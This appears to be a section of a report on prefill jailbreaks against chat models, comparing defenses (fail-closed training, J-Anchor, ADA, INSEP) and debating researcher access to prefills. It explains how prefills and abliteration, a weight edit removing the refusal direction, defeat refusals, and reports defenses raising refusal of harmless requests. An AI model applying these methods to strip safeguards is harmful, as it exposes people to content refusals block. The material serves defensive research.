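Coalson and Hong tried to make refusal harder to disable. In many chat models, removing a single direction from the hidden states disables refusals, and all six of the user-message attacks they studied weakened this direction. They call such a mechanism fail-open, like an electric lock that opens in a power cut. A fail-closed model would keep refusing when one of its refusal signals failed.

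Their training proceeds in rounds. The software finds a direction whose removal disables refusal, removes it from every hidden state, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without it. In the next round, it finds another direction, removes both and trains again. If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far, each hidden state *h* becomes

$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

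The model can then refuse only through a signal outside these directions. The software also trains the model, with nothing removed, to keep its answers to harmless requests close to its original ones.

After ten rounds on Llama3-8B, refusals no longer depended on any of the directions. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten from the finished model, harmful replies to plain requests rose only from 0% to 1%. In a version where each round removed only the latest direction, the rate rose to 97%.

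This redundancy protected some models against prefills much better than others. Coalson and Hong supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeing answer to five models. The average attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B stayed at or below 5.5% at every length, while Llama3-8B remained between 83.5% and 87.5%. Llama3-8B accounts for about four fifths of the remaining successes, and the other four models average about 6%.

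The six attacks through the user's message had an average success rate of 0.5% against Llama3-8B, the lowest of the five models. A low rate on those attacks therefore doesn't show how a model will handle a prefill. One possible explanation is that the model's refusal signals are all strongest at the start of a reply and fade together as it processes the opening, so ten signals would help little more than one. Coalson and Hong did not test this, but they concluded that some models may still need explicit training on prefills.

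The method reduced general ability very little, from an average of 63.4% to 62.9%. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the models answered fell more, from 92.4% to 79.6% on average, with the largest drop in Llama2-7B, from 72% to 46%. In Coalson and Hong's tests, three of the six attacks through the user's message adapted to the defense by searching for wording that worked on the defended model, but the prefills were fixed in advance.

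### Restoring refusal while the model runs

J-Anchor, the defense by Yang and colleagues, requires no training. It builds on their finding that the refusal signal fades as a model reads a supplied opening, while some of the harmfulness signal remains. The software measures both signals at the marker that begins the assistant turn, before the model has read any of the supplied words. If neither is clearly above the level of a harmless conversation, J-Anchor leaves the model alone. Otherwise, it sets a target for each refusal direction:

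$$z^{*}=\rho\,\max(z_R,\,z_H)$$

Here $z_R$ and $z_H$ are the refusal and harmfulness scores at the marker, in standard deviations above the harmless average, and ρ is 2 or 3 depending on the model. At every token of the opening, if the current refusal score is below the target, the software adds enough of the refusal direction to reach it.

Suppose the higher score at the marker is 1.5 and ρ is 2, so the target is 3. If the refusal score has dropped to 0.5 by the fifth word of the opening, the software adds the equivalent of 2.5 standard deviations. It keeps checking the refusal score while the model writes its own text, but then it intervenes only when the score falls below its original value at the marker.

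Yang and colleagues tested two attacks on four models with reasoning switched off. One used the same short agreeing opening for every request, and the other supplied the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer written by an uncensored model. The table gives attack success rates in percent on the StrongREJECT requests.

| Model | Short opening: no defense | Short opening: J-Anchor | 500 tokens: no defense | 500 tokens: J-Anchor |
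|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2 | 1.0 | 90.4 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.7 | 0.0 | 92.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3 | 0.3 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7 | 3.8 | 90.7 | 11.5 |

These tests used much longer openings than Coalson and Hong did, and the protection held on three of the four models. With the protection, scores on two sets of 100 math problems fell by at most three points, which could be due to chance for sets of that size.

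J-Anchor depends on the model detecting risk in the request before the opening begins. An attacker could try to prevent this by rewriting the request, as in the combined attack by Li and colleagues. If the model detected little or no risk in the rewritten request, J-Anchor would set its target too low or stay off. Yang and colleagues did not test this or any other attack designed to defeat their method.

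### Checking what the model writes

An output classifier checks the reply, and the software blocks or ends the reply if the classifier flags it as harmful. The classifier is separate from the model that writes the reply, so it doesn't have to continue from the supplied opening. It can catch a harmful answer whether the caller used prefill or another method to get it.

Yang and colleagues ran controlled tests of a related defense, Any-Depth Alignment (ADA), which applies Zhang and colleagues' classifier for inserted assistant markers every 25 tokens and ends the reply if it detects harm. With ADA, attacks using 500-token openings on StrongREJECT succeeded 0.3% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 8.9% on Gemma-4-E4B, 1.3% on Qwen3.5-4B and never on Qwen3-8B. ADA did better than J-Anchor on Qwen3-8B and worse on Gemma-4.

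Which defense does less harm to ordinary users depends on the model used to judge refusals. The table shows the percentage of 250 harmless XSTest requests that each model refused, as classified by WildGuard (a model trained to recognize refusals) and by DeepSeek-Flash (a general-purpose model).

| Model | WildGuard: no defense | WildGuard: J-Anchor | WildGuard: ADA | DeepSeek-Flash: no defense | DeepSeek-Flash: J-Anchor | DeepSeek-Flash: ADA |
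|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 12.0 | 16.0 | 60.4 | 9.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0 | 6.4 | 40.8 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 | 5.6 | 21.2 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

J-Anchor looks far better than ADA in Yang and colleagues' main comparison, which uses WildGuard as the judge. But when DeepSeek-Flash is the judge, ADA refuses slightly fewer harmless requests than J-Anchor on every model. The judges may have disagreed about replies that ADA cut off partway, which one could count as refusals and the other as attempts to help. J-Anchor has a clearer advantage on math problems. ADA lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on the harder set from 92% to 80%, presumably because it cut off some correct solutions.

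ADA's classifier reads the hidden states of the model it protects. A provider can instead use a separate model that reads only text, such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard. Researchers use these same models to judge attacks, and their mistakes matter more in a filter, where every harmful reply the classifier misses reaches the attacker. If the model complies with probability *c* and the classifier misses a share *m* of the harmful replies, the attack succeeds with probability

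$$c\times m$$

With *c* at 90% and *m* at 5%, a single attempt succeeds 4.5% of the time. Over 115 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is more than 99%. But the classifier would also have flagged about 98 of the replies, and a provider that monitors its accounts could suspend the attacker long before the 115th attempt. A classifier is therefore much more useful on a hosted service than you would expect from its miss rate alone.

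### When the attacker holds the weights

Someone who runs their own copy of a model can leave out J-Anchor, ADA or an output classifier, because all three are software that runs alongside the model. They also face no account suspension. Trained defenses are harder to avoid because they are part of the model's parameters, but anyone who has the parameters can change them.

One way is to retrain the model on examples of compliance. Another is abliteration, which edits the refusal direction out of the weights without any retraining. The attacker averages the model's hidden states for some harmful requests and for some harmless ones, and subtracts one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference gives a direction $\hat r$. The attacker then changes each weight matrix *W* that writes to the hidden states so that it can no longer write in that direction:

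$$W' = (I-\hat r\hat r^{\top})\,W$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. A small set of requests is enough, and free tools automate the process. On the undefended Qwen2.5-7B, Brugere and colleagues measured a harm score of 0.801 after basic abliteration, compared with 0.101 after an agreeing opening. Protecting that model only against the opening would have left the more effective attack available.

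A rational attacker uses whichever method costs least. If *c* stands for the cost of each method in time, money and skill, the cost of getting past the model's refusals is

$$C=\min(c_{\text{prefill}},\;c_{\text{edit}},\;c_{\text{retrain}})$$

A better defense against prefills raises *C*, the effort an attack requires, only until editing or retraining the model takes less effort than prefilling. Once someone publishes an uncensored copy, everyone else only needs to download it.

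INSEP tries to make editing harder too. It trains the model so that its hidden states for harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, which leaves abliteration with little to estimate. With *p* for a state's position along that direction, training reduces

$$d=\frac{(\text{mean of } p_{\text{harmful}}-\text{mean of } p_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\text{variance of } p_{\text{harmful}}+\text{variance of } p_{\text{harmless}}}$$

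On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP cut the harm score from 0.801 to 0.052 after basic abliteration, and from 0.847 to 0.171 after abliteration with Heretic, an automated tool that searches for effective edits. Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against retraining or against attackers who optimize a new direction on the defended model, and they claim only that it makes this type of attack harder.

The comparison also shows that defending a model against one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. ReFAT and ART, two earlier defenses, train a model to keep refusing after someone removes a refusal direction. On Qwen2.5-7B, ReFAT raised the harm score after an agreeing opening from 0.101 to 0.528, and ART raised it to 0.302. A developer who tested these models only against edited weights would have missed the increase.

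Open-weight models are still worth defending against prefills. Brugere and colleagues included prefills in their tests because they require few resources and are widely available. A prefill needs no access to the weights, so it also works for customers who can't edit or retrain the model but use it through a hosting service that accepts partial turns. A defense trained into the model protects it on every such service, including those that run no output classifier.

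The attacker's other options may also give worse answers than prefilling. Struppek and colleagues' judge mostly preferred GPT-OSS-120B's prefilled replies to those of an uncensored version, so an effective defense against prefills would push that model's attackers toward a less useful substitute. This reason does not apply to every model, since the judge preferred the uncensored version's replies for Qwen3-Next.

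Recovery training can also help when the caller writes none of the reply. Many attacks through the user's message get the model to begin by agreeing, and a model that can still refuse after a supplied agreement may also refuse after its own. In Coalson and Hong's tests, training on recovery examples cut the average success rate of six such attacks from 40.9% to 2.6% on Gemma2-2B and from 10.9% to 2.2% on Llama3-8B. On Gemma2-9B, the rate fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%.

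## Who should have this access?

A developer that rejects prefills on a closed model, whose weights are private, blocks both attackers and outside researchers from using them. This removes an easy way for attackers to get past refusals, but it also prevents researchers from testing what the model does after words it would rarely write itself. Researchers can't restore this access because only the developer controls the model's full input.

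### What outside researchers lose

Wang and colleagues wanted to study how models respond to prefills, so they first tested which models accepted them. They tried 75 combinations of model and provider, covering 14 developers, on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. They gave each combination three unfinished sentences, such as "I prefer coffee because I", and passed it only if the model continued all three instead of starting again. Only 23 combinations passed. The paper counts 22 usable models, perhaps because one model passed with two providers.

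None of the eight models in the main experiments came from OpenAI. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 appear only in tests that supplied complete earlier messages.

The researchers' workaround for closed models, an imitation reasoning block, is itself a prefill, so it doesn't work on a model that rejects prefills.

The table shows which kinds of study survive on such a model.

| What the study tests | On a closed model that rejects prefills | Nearest substitute |
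|---|---|---|
| Whether the model turns back after the start of a harmful answer | Impossible | An open-weight model |
| Whether the model completes a sentence that announces its secret | Impossible | An instruction to begin with those words |
| How a change to the model's reasoning affects its answer | Impossible if the API also hides or protects the reasoning | An open-weight model |
| Whether the model continues misconduct from earlier turns | Possible with past-turn insertion | None needed |
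| Whether the model disowns a word inserted as its complete answer | Possible with past-turn insertion | None needed |
| How hidden states change as the model reads an opening | Impossible even with prefills, because the API returns only text | An open-weight model |

In principle, a researcher could also wait for the model to write the opening itself. If it does so with probability π in each reply, the average number of replies needed to get one is

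$$\frac{1}{\pi}$$

In the invented example, the model agreed to a harmful request 2% of the time, so a researcher would need 50 replies on average to see what follows one agreement. The version that agreed 0.2% of the time would require 500. A particular wording is far rarer than agreement in general. If an opening has 25 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the researcher would need about 34 million replies on average. Telling the model to begin with the chosen words makes them more likely, but it also changes the request, and the model can refuse.

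Many studies that use prefills already run on open-weight models. Researchers who plant a secret in a model have to train it, and those who track the refusal signal have to read the model's hidden states. These researchers lose little directly when Anthropic rejects prefills, but they can't check whether their findings hold for the newest Claude models.

Bucknall and Trager (2023) collected 66 AI safety papers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. Of these, 32 studied models that the researchers or their employers had built, 22 studied open-source models, and only 6 relied entirely on an API. These figures suggest that a change to an API would affect a minority of safety research, but a count of published papers misses projects that researchers gave up. In 12 interviews, seven researchers, all based mainly in universities, said that access to models could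 decide whether they pursued a project at all.

One interviewee considered the best downloadable models "maybe borderline viable" for certain projects, because smaller models didn't show the behavior researchers wanted to study. Open-weight models have improved much since 2023, so this is probably less of a problem now. But models with similar abilities respond very differently to prefills, so researchers can't use even an equally capable open-weight model to learn how readily Claude stops partway through a harmful answer.

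Older closed models are only a temporary alternative, because their developers retire them. Bucknall and Trager recommended that providers keep old versions available so that research on them can continue after a new release.

### Withholding prefill from everyone

An API that accepts prefills lets every customer attack the model with one extra message and no expertise. Li and colleagues found that prefilling also strengthens other attacks. Most developers lose little when an API refuses prefills, since structured outputs control the format of an answer better than prefilling an opening brace did.

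Another argument concerns what an audit should measure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, lists as a strength of testing a system through its inputs and outputs that the results match how the system behaves in practice. If no customer can prefill a model, a harmful reply that an auditor gets by prefilling it is not one a customer could get the same way.

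That is a good reason to leave prefills out of an estimate of public misuse, but not out of research on a model's tendencies. An agent that works for hours may reach a situation that no short test would produce, and a prefill lets a researcher start a test from that situation. Structured outputs can't do this because they replace prefills only for formatting.

The size of the benefit is also hard to judge without figures on how often customers misused prefills, and customers can still insert past turns under the restriction. Even if the benefit is large, it comes from stopping people the company can't identify, so it doesn't follow that a known research team should face the same restriction.

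### Keeping it open

When a public API accepts prefills, researchers can use them without the developer's permission, so the developer can't choose who critiques its models. Andriushchenko's team could report how Claude models responded to prefills because the ordinary API accepted them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many other flaws that outside researchers found in released systems, including jailbreaks in less common languages and ways to remove safeguards through a company's own fine-tuning service.

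Outside auditors already have limited ways to test a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query a system and analyze its outputs. It argues that auditors limited to this access can miss jailbreaks and backdoors, because nobody can try more than a tiny part of the possible inputs. These auditors also can't test a model separately from the filters around it. An API that rejects prefills also restricts the inputs they can design.

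Prefill would not remove those limits, because it is a kind of input and an auditor who can prefill a model still has only black-box access. Casper and colleagues also warn that black-box results depend on how the evaluator writes the inputs, as the ten openings about the user's gender showed. Their argument supports giving auditors more than prefill, including access to hidden states and the ability to fine-tune the model.

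Supporters of open access can also point out that attackers have alternatives. Struppek and colleagues note that open-weight models support prefilling natively. An attacker can get harmful instructions from any model that is good enough, while a researcher studying Claude has to test Claude. Rejecting prefills on a closed model may therefore hinder the researcher more than the attacker.

This reasoning fails if the closed model can do harmful work that no open-weight model can, because the restriction then denies attackers something they can't get elsewhere. The argument for open access is therefore weakest for the most capable closed models, which outside researchers also have the most reason to examine.

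### Access by approval

A developer could instead accept prefills only from approved accounts. Proposals to give researchers different access predate Anthropic's restriction. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an article from the AI governance research center GovAI, suggested special logins that would give researchers deeper access than commercial users. Bucknall and Trager proposed "research APIs" for trusted researchers with relevant projects. These would show the probabilities of possible next tokens, allow fine-tuning and provide related versions of a model for comparison.

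*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) does not include prefill among the features it recommends, and its taxonomy of access has no category for it. Prefill would still fit the scheme well, because it reveals less about a model's construction than some of the access the paper does recommend. The paper warns that an evaluator could use token probabilities to work out details such as a model's size, whereas a prefill returns ordinary text. Anthropic already has the means to offer prefill, since its automated auditor could prefill Opus 4.6 after the public API had stopped accepting prefills. The main danger is that an approved user would misuse the answers or leak an effective prefill, which the company could make less likely by logging requests and limiting how long access lasts.

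Evaluators can use a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse, for some tests, but it can't fully replace prefill access to the released model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) recommends a helpful-only version for measuring the most a model can do on harmful tasks. It may well be better than a prefill for that purpose, because a prefill can lower the quality of an answer. But evaluators can't use it to test how well the released model's refusals hold up, or whether the released model would continue misconduct.

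The serious objection to approval is that the company decides who gets it. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's programs, while applicants without connections might never receive a reply. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it can't show how common this was. Even so, a company that approves researchers has a clear incentive to favor those who are unlikely to embarrass it.

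Reviewers who need a company's approval for access can still criticize its work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, drew on unpublished material from Anthropic for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and still found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. But this is one case of an established organization reviewing documents, so it is little evidence of whether an unknown university group could get permission to prefill a model.

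Someone other than the developer could decide who gets access. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits authorize researchers' accounts, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends a program with an independent mediator. Longpre and colleagues also call for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. This would protect researchers who test prefill attacks on an interface that accepts prefills, but it can't replace approved access because it wouldn't make other interfaces accept them.

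Approval by an independent body has the strongest case of the three policies. It keeps the attack away from anonymous customers and gives researchers the model they need to study, without letting the developer choose the researchers. It would still exclude some capable people, and another team could repeat an approved study only if it received the same access.

### Arrangements in 2026

Government institutes test some closed models before release, but their researchers can't necessarily prefill every model. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* has six authors, four of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute. The team still looked for models on OpenRouter, and reported that API support for prefills limited which ones they could include. The institute may have broader access in its confidential tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, it had less than a week to evaluate Claude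 Sonnet 4.5 before release. Sonnet 4.5 accepted prefills from ordinary customers, so that test doesn't show what access the institute gets to newer models.

Providers' research programs vary in what they offer. Bucknall and Trager reported in 2023 that OpenAI's program subsidized the cost of using its models. A subsidy lets researchers send more requests, but does not by itself change which requests the API accepts.

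Researchers were still asking for more access in 2026. In June, Fortune (2026) reported protests over limits that affected AI researchers' use of Claude Fable 5. One critic, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, wanted a program that would give academics and nonprofit workers access without the safeguards. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, he wrote that he lost more trust over the silent change than he would have over an open restriction. The dispute was not about prefill, but the difference between silent and open restrictions matters for prefill experiments too. Software that quietly closes a partial turn can spoil an experiment, whereas a researcher would notice a 400 error at once.

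An outside evaluator working inside a company could be well placed to use prefills, since a developer can run its own models without the public API's restrictions. But working there doesn't automatically give the evaluator permission to use every internal tool. The access terms would have to allow prefilling for the released version of the model as well as any helpful-only version.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not spell out what this means in practice, which in their view leaves room for disagreement about prefill. The code is more specific about time, suggesting at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

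To make "appropriate" more precise, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The lowest lets an evaluator query the model and see its outputs, the middle adds limited access to its internals, and the highest gives full access to them. Their list of access methods includes helpful-only models, visible reasoning, token probabilities and fine-tuning, but omits prefill. An evaluator with full access could almost certainly prefill the model. But at the lower levels, a company could provide every method on the list and still reject a partial assistant turn.

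AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations that Charnock and colleagues discuss, offers a more flexible criterion. It calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An evaluator testing whether a model abandons a harmful answer after starting it has a strong argument that sufficient access includes prefill. The standard would not require prefill for a test of how well the model translates French.

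Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results without it. For prefills, auditors would need to state whether they could begin the visible answer, begin the reasoning or only insert earlier turns. The term "black-box access" could describe an auditor who could do all of these or none of them.
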